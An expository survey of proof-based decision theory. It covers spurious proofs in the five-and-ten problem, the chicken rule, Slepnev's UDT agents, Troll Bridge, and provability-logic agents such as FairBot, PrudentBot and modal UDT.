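According to Nesov, Q() is dangerous because it accepts only the spurious argument and ignores the natural one, and because the agent acts on what Q() returns. An ordinary prover would accept either argument. Nesov called the selectiveness of Q() "motivated skepticism", and this selectiveness makes "if X is provable, then X" easy to prove.

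It makes no difference whether an adversary supplies the proof or the agent finds it. Casper (2020) makes this point about an agent that takes an action whenever it has a proof that it will, in *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries*, a survey of weaknesses in decision rules that an opponent could exploit. Such an agent can't end up with valid proofs for two incompatible actions. Once it has accepted a proof for one, it rejects proofs for the others, so proofs for those actions would no longer lead it to act. An earlier proof blocked gRR's argument in the same way.

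Slepnev's Q() takes exponential time because it tries every proof in turn. He reported that he had tried and failed to write a faster version that assembles the self-referential proof directly from the steps of Löb's theorem. gRR sketched a version that joins a proof of "if Q() returns a valid proof of X, then X" to a proof that Q() returns a valid proof of X. If something like this works, an adversary would not need an enormous search.

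Slepnev was more troubled by the possibility of building a bad prover by accident. Suppose that the branch of U() that returns 10 first runs a long and complicated computation. A natural proof that the action leading to this branch is best has to go through the computation. The spurious proof for action 1 doesn't, because the agent never enters that branch, so this proof is hardly any longer than before. A designer might then reasonably have the prover first consider the actions likely to have shorter proofs. If the prover starts by looking only for proofs that action 1 is best, no rival proof can come first and Löb's theorem applies again, leading to the same bad choice as a deliberately bad prover.

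If the long computation returns 0 instead of 10, action 1 is the best action. The agent may then choose it because of the spurious proof, without having worked out what the alternative yields. So a good choice does not show that the agent compared its actions correctly.

### A car that takes the slow road

In another example, an autonomous car chooses between two roads. The fast road gets it to its destination at 1 pm and the slow road at 2 pm. The car's program considers three arrival times, 1, 2 and 3 pm, and writes out all nine sentences of the form "the fast road implies arrival at s, and the slow road implies arrival at t". It shuffles the sentences and, for each in turn, tries all proofs of up to a million characters. When it finds a proof, it takes the road with the earlier time in that sentence.

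Suppose the shuffle puts this sentence first: "the fast road implies arrival at 3 pm, and the slow road implies arrival at 2 pm". If it has a proof within the limit, the car finds the proof before considering any other sentence, takes the slow road and arrives at 2 pm. Both halves of the sentence are then true, the half about the fast road because the car didn't take that road. Since a proof would make the sentence true, the sentence is provable by Löb's theorem, and the passenger arrives an hour late. The correct sentence has a much simpler proof, but the car never gets to it. If the shuffle had put the correct sentence first, the car would have taken the fast road.

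One critic of the example argued that the limit of a million characters blocks this reasoning, because Löb's theorem concerns proofs of any length. The reply was that a limit makes the argument more delicate, but that *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* provides a version of the theorem for reasoners with limited resources. The critic is right that the ordinary theorem doesn't settle the matter, but the bounded version shows that having a limit doesn't by itself block the reasoning. It does require the limit to be large enough, and the example includes no calculation of whether a million characters is. If the limit is too small, the car finds no proof of the bad sentence, goes on to the others, and may still take the fast road.

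The critic also found a mistake in an earlier version, in which the car looked for a proof that each sentence was consistent with its model of the world. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent system with enough arithmetic can't prove this about any sentence, because doing so would prove its own consistency. That car would have gone through its whole list without finding a proof. In the corrected version, the car looks for a proof of the sentence itself.

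### True conditionals, wrongly used

PA proves nothing false in any of these examples. "A() = 10 implies U() = 0" is true of an agent that returns 5. But the agent uses the sentence as if it meant "if I took the $10, I would get nothing", which is false. A material conditional gives no information about what would happen if the agent acted differently.

There is no agreed formal statement to replace it. Soares and Fallenstein ask how to construct a world in which a deterministic part of the environment does something it doesn't actually do, and say there is no satisfactory theory of this yet. Since A() is a fixed program, "A() returns 10" is logically impossible if A() returns 5. Demski and Garrabrant therefore say that the agent needs "counterlogicals", which describe what would follow if a logical falsehood were true, and that this rules out most existing accounts of counterfactuals.

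A programmer can see the mistake by replacing A() with a program that returns 10 and watching U() return 10. But Demski and Garrabrant point out that to do this, the programmer must already have divided the world into the agent and everything else, with a gap where the agent goes, "which is most of the work". The agent has only U(), a program without inputs, and has to find the gap itself. Experience won't correct the mistake either, because the agent never takes the $10 and so never observes what that pays.

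People seem to manage without solving this problem. Someone who is sure of taking the $10 may believe something absurd about what taking the $5 would involve, such as having gone blind. This does no harm, because the $5 still looks like the worse choice. The formal agent can instead be sure of taking the $5 and hold an absurd belief about taking the $10.

Fallenstein argues in *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism* that the difficulty arises because the agent compares actions. An agent that only has to prove "if I take this action, I get at least 7" makes the condition true by acting, so a spurious claim about another action can't mislead it. Realistic agents can seldom prove that an action is the best one, but the problem can still affect them. Fallenstein's example is the "meliorizer", an agent that abandons its fallback action only for one it can prove to be better. It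 still needs a proved value for the fallback, and this value can be spurious. The agent in *Embedded Agency* is a meliorizer whose fallback is to take the $10.

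## Stopping the agent from proving its own choice in advance

When the real payoff of an action is easy to prove, an agent can prove a wrong payoff only if it can also prove that it won't take the action. Designers have therefore tried to stop the agent from proving what it will do. Nesov and Slepnev gave it a rule that would make the conclusion of any such proof false. Others proposed hiding the agent's source code from its prover, or having the agent occasionally act at random.

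### The chicken rule with a halting oracle

The chicken rule tells the agent to take at once any action that it has proved it will not take. Nesov formulated the rule, and Slepnev built an agent around it in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*. The agent uses its oracle only to find out whether a statement has a proof in some formal system S, such as PA:

```
def A():
    for each action a:
        if S proves "A() != a": return a      # the chicken rule
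    for each action a:
        if S proves "A() = a implies U() = u" for some u:
            value[a] = u
        otherwise: give up
    return the action with the highest value
```

There is no limit on proof length. One reader doubted that an oracle can answer questions about programs that call the oracle, as A() does. Slepnev replied that the agent only asks whether a search through all proofs in S would find a proof of a certain statement, and this search doesn't call the oracle. The statements do mention A(), so S needs some axiom about the oracle. Assuming that the same question always gets the same answer is enough.

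Slepnev proves that this agent takes one box in Newcomb's problem, using two lemmas.

**Lemma 1.** S proves that A() = 1 implies U() = 1,000,000, and that A() = 2 implies U() = 1,000.

The proofs are the same as for Slepnev's earlier agent.

**Lemma 2.** If S is sound, it proves no other utility for either action.

Suppose S also proved that A() = 1 implies U() = 42. Together with Lemma 1, this gives two values of U() for A() = 1, so S would prove A() ≠ 1. The chicken rule would then make A() return an action that S has proved it does not return. S would have proved a falsehood and so be unsound.

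For the same reason, a sound S never triggers the chicken rule. The agent goes on to the second loop, finds values of 1,000,000 for action 1 and 1,000 for action 2, and takes one box. Slepnev's earlier agent was guaranteed to have the right value only for the action it took, while this one has the right value for both. Whenever S proves that some action is the best, the agent takes it.

### Why consistency is not enough

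Slepnev first wrote that a violation of Lemma 2 would make S inconsistent, but changed this to "unsound" after a reader corrected him. If A() were an ordinary program that halts, S could prove what it returns by writing out each step of the run. But A() calls an oracle, whose work S can't write out.

Suppose the agent checks action 1 first. If S proved A() ≠ 1, the agent would return 1. S could prove this too, because it can verify that its own proof of A() ≠ 1 exists, and S would then be inconsistent. So for the first action, the consistency of S is enough to rule out such a proof. To prove that the agent returns 2 under the chicken rule, S would also have to prove that the check on action 1 failed, which means proving that S has no proof of A() ≠ 1. A consistent system can't prove any statement to be unprovable in that system, because doing so would prove its own consistency.

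In the comments, readers worked out a result that shows what goes wrong. Let S be PA with the false axiom "PA is inconsistent" added. S is consistent, but it proves its own inconsistency. It therefore proves that S proves every statement, including A() ≠ 1. From this it proves that the chicken rule makes A() return 1, and so that A() ≠ 2. When the agent checks action 1, it finds no proof of A() ≠ 1, because S is in fact consistent. It then checks action 2, finds the proof of A() ≠ 2, and takes action 2, which means taking both boxes. It would take action 2 in any other world, whatever the payoffs.

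The chicken rule responds only to proofs in S, which answers another reader's objection that Slepnev's argument defeats itself. The reader reasoned that anyone who proves A() = 1 has also proved A() ≠ 2, which should trigger the rule. If S is PA, the argument belongs to a stronger system, such as the usual axioms of set theory, and S can't prove Lemma 2.

Nesov noticed that the rule also gives a meaning to "what would happen if the agent did a". Since S never refutes A() = a, adding that statement to S as an axiom gives a consistent theory for each action. He soon found this less interesting, because a designer could get the same theories by replacing every copy of the agent in the world with an equivalent program that S can't analyse. The designer would first have to find the copies, though, which was the original problem.

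Slepnev claimed the result only for simple problems like Newcomb's and for the Prisoner's Dilemma between identical agents with symmetric payoffs. He had no good solution for games between different agents.

### A version without the oracle

A reader asked whether an agent could classify "P implies Q" as spurious if the shortest way to prove it is by refuting P. Slepnev answered that others had already suggested this, and that he could defeat the test by choosing a formal system that makes some proofs longer than others. Any guarantee would then depend on the exact order in which the agent lists proofs.

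A few months later he published an agent that needs no oracle and makes the competing proofs long by its own behaviour:

```
def A():
    search for proofs until every action a has one of the form
        "A() = a implies U() = u"
    L = the length of the longest proof found
    if a proof shorter than 10^L shows "A() != a" for some a: return a
    return the action with the highest u found
```

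Suppose a world pays 5 for action 1 and 10 for action 2, and the first proof the agent finds about action 2 is spurious and gives it a utility of 0. That proof has to state what it proves, so it is probably longer than the source code of U(), and L is at least as large. The correct proof, which gives action 2 a utility of 10, only has to trace a few lines of U(), so it is far shorter than 10^L. Joining the two proofs gives a proof of A() ≠ 2 that is also shorter than 10^L. The agent finds this proof and returns 2. Since the agent is a program that halts, PA also proves that it returns 2, so PA is inconsistent. Therefore, if PA is consistent, the agent never finds the spurious proof, and it takes action 2 and gets 10.

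Some readers asked why the second search has to go so much further than the first, and whether L + 1 would do. Nesov answered that one action might then have two proofs with different utilities, one of length L and one of length L + 10, and such a small difference in length is no reason to believe the shorter proof. With 10^L, any proof that gives the action a different utility is far longer than the one the agent uses. If L is 100, for instance, there is no proof of A() ≠ a with fewer than 10^100 symbols. Slepnev thought that L + 1 would probably work in practice, but the larger bound makes it easier to prove things about the agent.

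The argument fails if the spurious proof is exponentially shorter than the correct one. Suppose the branch that pays 10 first runs a computation so long that any proof tracing it exceeds 10^L symbols. The second search then doesn't reach the proof of A() ≠ 2, and the agent may take action 1. Slepnev expected that someone could construct a world that defeats the agent this way, but he hadn't found one. Replacing 10^L with a faster-growing function would increase the gap in proof length needed to defeat the agent, but wouldn't rule out such a gap.

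The guarantee also depends on how the programmer wrote U(), because another program that returns the same number may require much longer proofs. Slepnev accepted this because world programs take no input, so any two that return the same number are logically equivalent. A world that ignores the agent and always returns 10 is equivalent to U() if the agent takes action 2, but the agent does not face the same choice in it.

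### An agent that is a formula

Nisan Stiennon (2012), in *Formulas of arithmetic that behave like decision agents*, wrote out the proofs for an agent that is a formula of PA instead of a program. The formula takes two inputs, the code number of a world and a number i that tells the agent which player it is. Its value is one of two actions, C or D:

- D, if PA proves that the value is C;
- otherwise C, if PA proves that the value is D;
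- otherwise C, if for some a greater than b, PA proves that C gives player i a payoff of a and D gives player i a payoff of b;
- otherwise D.

The diagonal lemma allows the formula to refer to itself. Nisan at first called the underlying function computable, but a reader noticed the mistake. The function can't be computable because its value depends on whether certain statements have proofs at all. If a program computed it, PA would prove the value, and the first two clauses would make that value wrong.

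The results assume that PA remains consistent when "PA is consistent" becomes an axiom. This assumption is stronger than the consistency of PA and weaker than its soundness. The first clause applies only if PA is inconsistent, and the second only if the extended system is inconsistent, so under this assumption the agent reaches the third clause. If a world gives one fixed payoff for C and another for D, the agent returns C exactly when C's payoff is higher.

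The harder result concerns the Prisoner's Dilemma, with payoffs of 1 each for mutual cooperation, 0 each for mutual defection, 2 for a lone defector and −1 for a lone cooperator. Both players use the formula, one with i = 0 and the other with i = 1, so PA has to prove that they make the same move. It can do this by going through three cases:

1. PA is inconsistent. Then PA proves everything, and the first clause makes both players return D.
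2. PA is consistent, but the extended system isn't. Then the second clause makes both return C.
3. Both systems are consistent. If one player returns C, PA has proved that C pays this player more than D. The payoffs allow this only if PA has proved that C leads to 1 and D to 0, and so that the two moves match. But then PA also proves that C leads to 1 and D to 0 for the other player, who returns C too.

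The moves match in every case, so PA proves that they match without proving its own consistency. Therefore C leads to 1 and D leads to 0, and both players cooperate.

Nisan first proved this with Löb's theorem. Slepnev objected that a properly symmetric agent shouldn't need the theorem, and Nisan later posted the proof by cases. The formula treats C and D differently, so Nisan also considered whether the players still reach the cooperative outcome when C and D swap their effects. They do, but this was only a conjecture until it was proved in the comments. The post leaves open how to extend the formula to more than two actions, to unequal payoffs and to uncertainty.

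### Hiding the agent's source code

The derivation that leads an agent to take $5 instead of $10 uses the agent's source code to show that the agent would act on a proof if it found one. A reader of Slepnev's posts suggested withholding the code from the prover. The prover would receive the world program with a symbol x in place of each call to A(), and its only assumption about x would be that it is one of the available actions.

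This does block spurious proofs. Suppose PA could prove "if x is 10, the world pays 0" without any other information about x. The same proof would work with any action in place of x, including 10, so PA would prove that the world pays 0 when the agent takes the $10. But PA can also prove that the world pays 10 in that case, by evaluating the program with 10 in place of x, so PA would be inconsistent. This repair assumes only that PA is consistent, and it needs neither an oracle nor the chicken rule. It also handles Newcomb's problem, since the proofs in Lemma 1 don't use the source code of A().

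Like substituting constants, this approach fails in Nesov's variant, where the predictor runs A2(), a program equivalent to A() but written differently. The prover replaces A() with x but leaves A2() unchanged, so taking both boxes looks better. Proving that the two programs return the same action requires the source code of both, and the prover has only one. Slepnev's oracle agent keeps its source code, so it can use such a proof.

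The reader proposed a compromise in which the agent first uses its source code to find its copies in the world, replaces each with x, and then ignores the code. Comparing text is enough to find exact copies, but finding A2() requires a prover, which brings back the old difficulty. If the prover can prove that A() returns 2, it can also prove that A() equals any other expression whose value is 2, so the agent might mistake an ordinary 2 in the world program for a copy of itself.

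In another proposal, the agent considers an action a by assuming "A() = a" and then adding the rest of its knowledge one item at a time, dropping any item that contradicts what it has so far. The source code of A() comes last, so the agent drops that. Slepnev replied that nobody knows how to compute one of the earlier items, the world without the agent. Doing so would require a way to remove one program from another that may contain it in a form that is hard to recognize.

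### Acting at random

An agent that uses probabilities instead of proofs has the same problem. Demski and Garrabrant point out that standard Bayesian reasoning gives every logical truth a probability of 1. A Bayesian agent that knows its own source code is therefore certain of which action it will take, and it can't calculate expected utilities for its other actions.

More realistic agents don't know every logical truth. Logical induction, an algorithm that MIRI researchers published in 2016, assigns probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has proved or refuted. It treats the probabilities as prices in a market where simple programs trade, and sets them so that no trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. An agent can use these probabilities to estimate the payoff of each action. But if it becomes almost certain that it will take the $5, its estimate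 for the $10 may be absurd, and it won't discover the error because it never takes the $10.

The usual remedy is exploration, which means the agent acts at random with some small probability. If it faces the five-and-ten problem repeatedly, it will sometimes take the $10, receive $10 and correct its estimate. According to Demski and Garrabrant, this works only if the agent can't predict when it is about to explore. If it can, it may treat exploration as a special case and learn nothing from it about its ordinary decisions. They suggest that a good way to explore is to have the agent take a different action whenever it is too sure of its choice, which is the chicken rule with near-certainty in place of proof.

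An agent can learn the wrong lesson even from unpredictable exploration, because it sees only what happens when it acts unexpectedly. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent applying for a job as a security guard. The interviewer can read its source code and wants a guard who won't steal. A rare, random theft might go unpredicted or unpunished, so the agent learns that stealing is worthwhile. If it then made stealing its policy, the interviewer would see this in the code and not hire it.

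Newcomb's problem raises a related difficulty. A commenter on *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* suggested assuming, for the purpose of proofs, that each copy of the agent has a small chance of acting at random. Slepnev answered that the copies would have to use correlated randomness. Suppose the player and the predictor's copy each have an independent 2% chance of choosing by coin toss, and the agent normally takes both boxes. If the player takes one box, its own coin toss must be the cause. That toss doesn't affect the prediction, so the predictor's copy still has only a 1% chance of returning "one box". Taking one box is then worth 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000 on average and taking both is worth $11,000, so the agent keeps taking both. If both copies used the same coin toss, the agent would see that taking one box is better, but the designer would have had to tell it where its copies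 are.

### Troll Bridge

In the problem known as Troll Bridge, the chicken rule itself leads to a bad proof. The logician Sam Eisenstat worked out the result, and Demski wrote it up. An agent can cross a bridge, which is worth 10, or stay where it is, which is worth 0. A troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses for a bad reason, and the agent then gets −10. In the simplest version, the bad reason is that PA is inconsistent:

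```
def U():
    if A() == cross and PA is inconsistent: return -10
    if A() == cross: return 10
    return 0

def A():
    if PA proves "A() = cross implies U() = 10": return cross
    if PA proves "A() = stay implies U() = 10": return stay
    if PA proves "A() = cross implies U() = 0": return cross
    return stay
```

The agent looks for the best outcome first, as in Soares and Fallenstein's proof-based UDT, and its first line acts as a chicken rule. If PA proves that the agent won't cross, it also proves that crossing implies 10, because a false condition implies anything, and the agent then crosses.

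Let Q be the sentence "A() = cross implies U() = −10". PA can reason as follows:

1. Suppose □Q, and suppose that the agent crosses.
2. According to its code, the agent crosses only if PA proves that crossing implies 10 or that crossing implies 0.
3. PA also proves Q, so it proves two different utilities for crossing. It therefore proves that the agent does not cross.
4. From this, PA proves that crossing implies 10. The agent acts on such a proof, so PA also proves that the agent crosses.
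5. PA is therefore inconsistent. The troll blows up the bridge, and U() returns −10.
6. So if □Q holds, crossing implies −10. In other words, □Q → Q.
7. By Löb's theorem, PA proves Q.

If PA is consistent, it proves no other utility for crossing, because by steps 3 to 5 such a proof would mean that PA is inconsistent. The agent stays and gets 0. But the bridge is safe if PA is consistent, so a program that just returned "cross" would get 10.

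An agent that acts only on proofs understandably doesn't cross the bridge, because PA can't prove its own consistency. Demski objects to the agent's reason for not crossing. The agent should be unsure what would happen if it crossed, yet it has proved that the bridge would blow up.

With probabilities, the same reasoning leads to a clear mistake. Suppose the agent gives probability 1 to whatever it can prove. It takes the action with the higher expected utility and stays if there is a tie, except that its chicken rule makes it cross if it gives crossing a probability of zero. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of this rule. If PA proves Q, the agent expects −10 from crossing and 0 from staying, so only the chicken rule could make it cross, and the troll would then blow up the bridge. Hence □Q → Q, and Löb's theorem again gives Q.

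An agent that saw a 1% risk of an explosion would value crossing at 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 10 = 9.8 and would cross. This agent is certain that crossing would cause an explosion, so it values crossing at −10. Reducing the damage to 0.000001 wouldn't make it cross, because not crossing is worth 0, which is still better. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021), Demski explains that refusing because of a strong prior belief that PA is inconsistent would be reasonable. Here the agent refuses regardless of what it believed at the start.

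In a version of the problem for agents that explore, the troll blows up the bridge whenever the agent crosses at random. Demski claims, without giving a proof, that an agent using logical induction could cross safely for a long time, earning 10 each time, then discover the Löb argument and stop. An agent that learns by trial and error, without any logic, can also have trouble with this troll, because the bridge blows up every time it explores by crossing. But if it starts out believing that crossing is good, it crosses, gets 10 and keeps crossing.

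### Which step to reject

Some readers deny that the agent is making a mistake. They argue that an agent that needs a proof to act could cross only if its logic were broken, so it is right to expect the worst if it crosses. Demski nearly grants this for the agent that relies only on proofs, but not for the one with probabilities, which could have crossed as a calculated risk. He compares its reasoning to that of a chess player who sees that putting the queen in danger forces checkmate in four moves. The player reasons that only bad players endanger their queen and that a bad player would bungle the checkmate, so the move must be bad. The player's only reason to expect to bungle the checkmate is the assumption that the move is bad.

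Another reply targets step 2. If the last line of the code returned "cross" instead of "stay", the agent could cross without having proved anything, and the derivation would fail. Demski answers that the troll can be changed too, so that it blows up the bridge whenever the agent reaches its last line. The derivation then seems to work again, though he had not checked it in detail. He adds that it would already be worrying if an agent's good sense depended on its default action.

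Removing the chicken rule would block step 4, but it would also allow the ordinary spurious proofs again, and these are much more common than trolls.

The agent might also stop thinking before it finds the proof, or give proofs less than full weight. Either change drops the assumption that whatever PA proves determines the agent's expectations. But the proof is short, so the agent would have to stop early, before most of its other reasoning has become reliable. *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* calls this looser treatment of logic unprincipled, because respecting logic more closely generally improves an agent's beliefs but here makes its decision worse.

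Demski's own proposal is to reject the inference from "the agent has proved that crossing leads to −10" to "the agent does not cross". The agents in Troll Bridge evaluate an action by adding it to what they know and seeing what follows, as they would with a piece of news. Demski would have the agent keep a separate estimate of each action's value, which proofs about the action don't automatically override. Suppose that this estimate is 10 for crossing and 0 for staying. Even if PA proved Q, the agent would cross because crossing looked better, so the troll would leave the bridge alone. PA can then no longer derive Q from □Q, and Löb's theorem doesn't apply. Since PA doesn't prove Q, the separate estimate need not conflict with what the agent expects on learning that it crosses.

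A troll could instead punish any agent whose separate estimate differs from its ordinary expectations. Demski replies that nobody should cross that troll's bridge, so refusing to cross would no longer be a mistake.

The proposal still needs a rule for producing the separate estimates. They can't be arbitrary, because Demski also argues that a bookmaker can exploit an agent whose separate estimates differ from its ordinary expectations. He wants the two to converge as the agent gains experience, but still be able to differ in hypothetical cases, such as supposing that PA proves Q. He had not built an agent that does this.

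## Agents whose behaviour a decision algorithm can compute

Almost every argument about these agents has depended on showing whether PA proves some statement. Each case needed its own reasoning, and mistakes are easy to make. A table with a few rows can replace this reasoning for a large family of agents and worlds, those built only from logical connectives and claims about what is provable. The calculation always halts, even though the agents themselves would search forever for a proof that doesn't exist.

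### Provability logic and its fixed points

A formula of the provability logic GL can contain variables such as p and q, the constants ⊤ (true) and ⊥ (false), the usual connectives, and □. It can't mention numbers or programs. To translate it into arithmetic, one replaces each variable with a sentence of arithmetic and reads □ as "PA proves that". So □⊥ states that PA is inconsistent, and ¬□⊥ states that PA is consistent.

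The axioms of GL are the tautologies of ordinary propositional logic and all formulas of two further forms:

- □(A → B) → (□A → □B)
- □(□A → A) → □A

Provability logic also has two rules: from A and A → B, infer B; and from A, infer □A. The second rule is the derivability condition D1. The axiom □(A → B) → (□A → □B) is D2, and the axiom □(□A → A) → □A is Löb's theorem stated inside the logic. D3 needs no axiom because it follows from the rest. Gödel remarked in 1933 that provability can be viewed as a modal operator, and logicians have studied it as one since the early 1970s, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

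Robert Solovay showed in 1976 that GL, with these axioms, proves a formula exactly when PA proves every translation of it. *A primer on provability logic* advises readers not to memorize the axioms, since an argument that PA proves every translation of a formula also shows that GL proves the formula.

Agents that reason about each other have circular definitions. Some circular definitions have no solution, such as "p is true exactly when p is false". Others have more than one, such as "p is true exactly when p is true". Neither happens in GL if every p on the right-hand side is inside a box. By the fixed-point theorem, any such formula φ(p) has a solution, which is a formula ψ without p for which GL proves ψ ↔ φ(ψ), and any two solutions are provably equivalent. For example, the solution of p ↔ □p is ⊤, which answers Henkin's question about a sentence equivalent to its own provability. The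 solution of p ↔ ¬□p is ¬□⊥, so a sentence equivalent to its own unprovability is also equivalent to the consistency of PA. The theorem also covers several definitions that refer to each other.

Barasz and colleagues extend the uniqueness result to arithmetic. If two sentences of arithmetic satisfy the same definition of this kind, PA proves them equivalent. Two programmers can therefore write the same agent in different languages, with different quines, and both versions will make the same choice.

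### How the table works

Take a series of levels numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on. Logicians call them possible worlds, but they have nothing to do with the world program. The algorithm has three rules:

1. At each level, ⊤ is true, ⊥ is false, and the connectives work as usual.
2. □P is true at level n if P is true at every level below n.
3. Start at level 0 and work upwards until the values settle. The settled value is what the agent does.

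A circular definition causes no trouble here, because everything inside a box refers to lower levels, whose values are already in the table.

Level 0 has no levels below it, so every □P is true there, even □⊥. One can think of it as an imaginary situation in which PA is inconsistent and proves everything. At level 1, □⊥ is false but □□⊥ is true, so PA is consistent but proves that it isn't. At each higher level, the false statement that PA proves has one more □ in front of ⊥. If PA is sound, it proves none of these false statements, and the settled values are the actual truth values.

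The values settle because each boxed statement can change its value only once. If P is false at some level, □P is false at every level above it. If no boxed statement changes between one level and the next, the two levels agree on everything, and all later levels agree with them. With N different boxed statements, the values therefore settle by level N.

The table also shows what PA proves, because PA proves a formula without variables exactly when it is true at every level. Let PA+1 be PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent, PA+2 be PA+1 plus the axiom that PA+1 is consistent, and so on. PA+n proves exactly the formulas without variables that are true at level n and above.

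### FairBot

FairBot plays the Prisoner's Dilemma against an opponent X whose source code it can read. It cooperates if PA proves that X cooperates with FairBot, and otherwise defects. As a formula:

FairBot cooperates with X ↔ □(X cooperates with FairBot)

DefectBot always defects. The table shows what FairBot does against a copy of itself and against DefectBot:

| Level | FairBot against FairBot | FairBot against DefectBot |
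|---|---|---|
| 0 | cooperates | cooperates |
| 1 | cooperates | defects |
| 2 | cooperates | defects |

At level 0 every box is true, so FairBot cooperates in both games. At level 1 it cooperates only if its opponent cooperated at level 0, which its copy did and DefectBot did not. The same holds at every later level, so FairBot cooperates with its copy and defects against DefectBot.

Two FairBots cooperate with each other, which isn't obvious beforehand because mutual defection also seems consistent. Slepnev first proved this, and Barasz and colleagues give a proof that doesn't rely on the players being identical. Let A be "the first FairBot cooperates" and B be "the second FairBot cooperates". From the source code, PA proves □A → B and □B → A. A proof of A ∧ B gives a proof of each, so PA also proves □(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B). By Löb's theorem, PA proves A ∧ B. The two FairBots can also use different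 proof systems. For example, one that searches PA with the false axiom "PA is inconsistent" cooperates with one that searches PA+1.

FairBot cooperates only when it has a proof that its opponent will cooperate too, so if PA is sound, no opponent can exploit it. But it also cooperates with CooperateBot, which always cooperates, and so FairBot gets 3 when it could have got 5 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues count this as a fault. They argue that many things in the world can play the part of CooperateBot without giving anyone a reason to cooperate in return, and they illustrate this with a joke about a cold. The virus in a sense "cooperated" with its host, because it could have mutated and put the host in hospital but didn't, yet nobody thinks the host should repay it by going out and infecting friends.

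### PrudentBot and the extra axiom

PrudentBot adds a second test. It cooperates with X if PA proves that X cooperates with PrudentBot and PA+1 proves that X defects against DefectBot. CooperateBot fails the second test. A proof in PA+1 is a proof in PA that assumes PA is consistent, so GL can express the second test as □(¬□⊥ → X defects against DefectBot).

Against CooperateBot, the first test succeeds at every level. The second works out as follows:

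| Level | If PA is consistent, CooperateBot defects against DefectBot | PA proves the previous column | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | true | true | cooperates |
| 1 | false | true | cooperates |
| 2 | false | false | defects |
| 3 | false | false | defects |

The conditional is true at level 0 only because the statement "PA is inconsistent" is true there. The conditional is false from level 1 on, so its box (the statement that PA proves the conditional) is false from level 2 on. PrudentBot therefore defects.

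PrudentBot needs PA+1 because PA alone can't prove that a cautious agent defects against DefectBot. Take FairBot. It defects against DefectBot because PA has no proof that DefectBot cooperates. PA can't prove that any statement is unprovable in PA, but PA+1 can prove it of this one. The next table compares PrudentBot with a weaker version that uses PA for both tests:

| Level | Either version against DefectBot | Weaker version against itself | PrudentBot against itself |
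|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | cooperates | cooperates | cooperates |
| 1 | defects | defects | cooperates |
| 2 | defects | defects | cooperates |

At level 1, the weaker version checks whether its copy defected against DefectBot at level 0. The copy did not defect, so the weaker version defects against it. PrudentBot's second test ignores level 0, where PA is inconsistent, so PrudentBot's copy passes. PrudentBot also cooperates with FairBot. According to Barasz and colleagues, a much stronger system for the second test would let PrudentBot cooperate with more opponents at no extra risk.

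Both programs are modal agents. A modal agent's choice depends only on what is provable about its opponent's behaviour towards it and towards simpler modal agents. The program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself is not a modal agent, because its choice depends on the opponent's text. Barasz and colleagues also prove that PrudentBot must consider how its opponent treats a third party such as DefectBot. Suppose that an agent considers only how the opponent treats it, and PA proves that the agent cooperates with FairBot. Then PA also proves that FairBot cooperates in return. The agent's proofs therefore cannot distinguish FairBot from CooperateBot, so the agent cooperates with CooperateBot too.

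### Modal UDT

Slepnev proposed expressing his updateless agent, which uses a halting oracle, as a formula of GL. *From halting oracles to modal logic* explains the translation. The agent refers to the world only inside statements whose provability it checks, so the world appears only inside boxes in the agent's formula. The world program can run the agent, so the agent may also appear outside boxes in the world's formula. Substituting the world's formula into the agent's puts every reference the agent makes to itself inside a box, so the fixed-point theorem guarantees a definite action.

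The resulting agent, modal UDT, follows the same rule as proof-based UDT. It goes through the outcomes from best to worst and takes the first action that PA proves to imply the outcome under consideration. If there is no such action for any outcome, it takes a default action.

In the five-and-ten problem, suppose that it tries the $5 before the $10. It first checks whether taking the $5 implies receiving $10, then whether taking the $10 does:

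| Level | PA proves "$5 taken implies $10 received" | PA proves "$10 taken implies $10 received" | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | true | true | takes the $5 |
| 1 | false | true | takes the $10 |
| 2 | false | true | takes the $10 |

At level 0 everything is provable, so the agent acts on the first statement it checks and takes the $5. That makes the statement false at level 0 and therefore unprovable at every higher level, where the agent moves on to the second statement and takes the $10. As in Troll Bridge, the search order replaces a separate chicken rule.

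### A program that fills in the table

Mihaly Barasz and Marcello Herreshoff, who helped develop modal agents, wrote a Haskell program that computes what any two such agents do against each other. Its output confirmed the results in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*. In February 2015, Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares extended the program to modal UDT. They wrote the extension quickly, did not guarantee that it was correct, and asked others to check the code.

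They tried the program on a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor also searches for proofs. The predictor puts $1,000,000 in the second box only if PA proves that the agent will take only that box. The program computed that modal UDT takes whatever action its designer chose as the default. This contradicted a proof they had worked out on a whiteboard. They found a mistake in that proof, and then proved by hand that the program was right.

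The table for this problem has only a few rows. Suppose that for each outcome the agent tries taking one box before taking both:

| Level | Second box | Action | Statement the agent acts on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | full | one box | one box implies $1,001,000 |
| 1 | full | both boxes | both boxes implies $1,001,000 |
| 2 | empty | both boxes | both boxes implies $1,001,000 |
| 3 | empty | one box | one box implies $1,000,000 |
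| 4 | empty | default | none |

By level 4, each of the eight possible statements has been false at some lower level, so the agent has no statement to act on. The second box stays empty because PA doesn't prove that the agent takes one box. If the agent takes both boxes by default, it gets $1,000, and if it takes one by default, it gets nothing. A program that just returned "one box" would get $1,000,000.

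### Worlds built to defeat a given agent

The predictor in this example reacts to what PA can prove about the agent, so two agents that take the same action may receive different payoffs. In other worlds, which Benson-Tilsen calls "behavioral" and Fallenstein calls "fair", the payoff depends only on the action. A LessWrong user called drnickbone argued informally that no decision theory, including modal UDT, can do as well as possible in all of these worlds, and Fallenstein turned the argument into a proof in GL.

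For any decision theory T that GL can express, we can build a world that first computes what T would do in that world. An agent that takes the same action as T gets the second-best outcome, and an agent that acts differently gets the best one. The world is fair because the outcome depends only on the agent's action, yet T does worse than an agent that always takes some other action. Fallenstein called such problems "evil".

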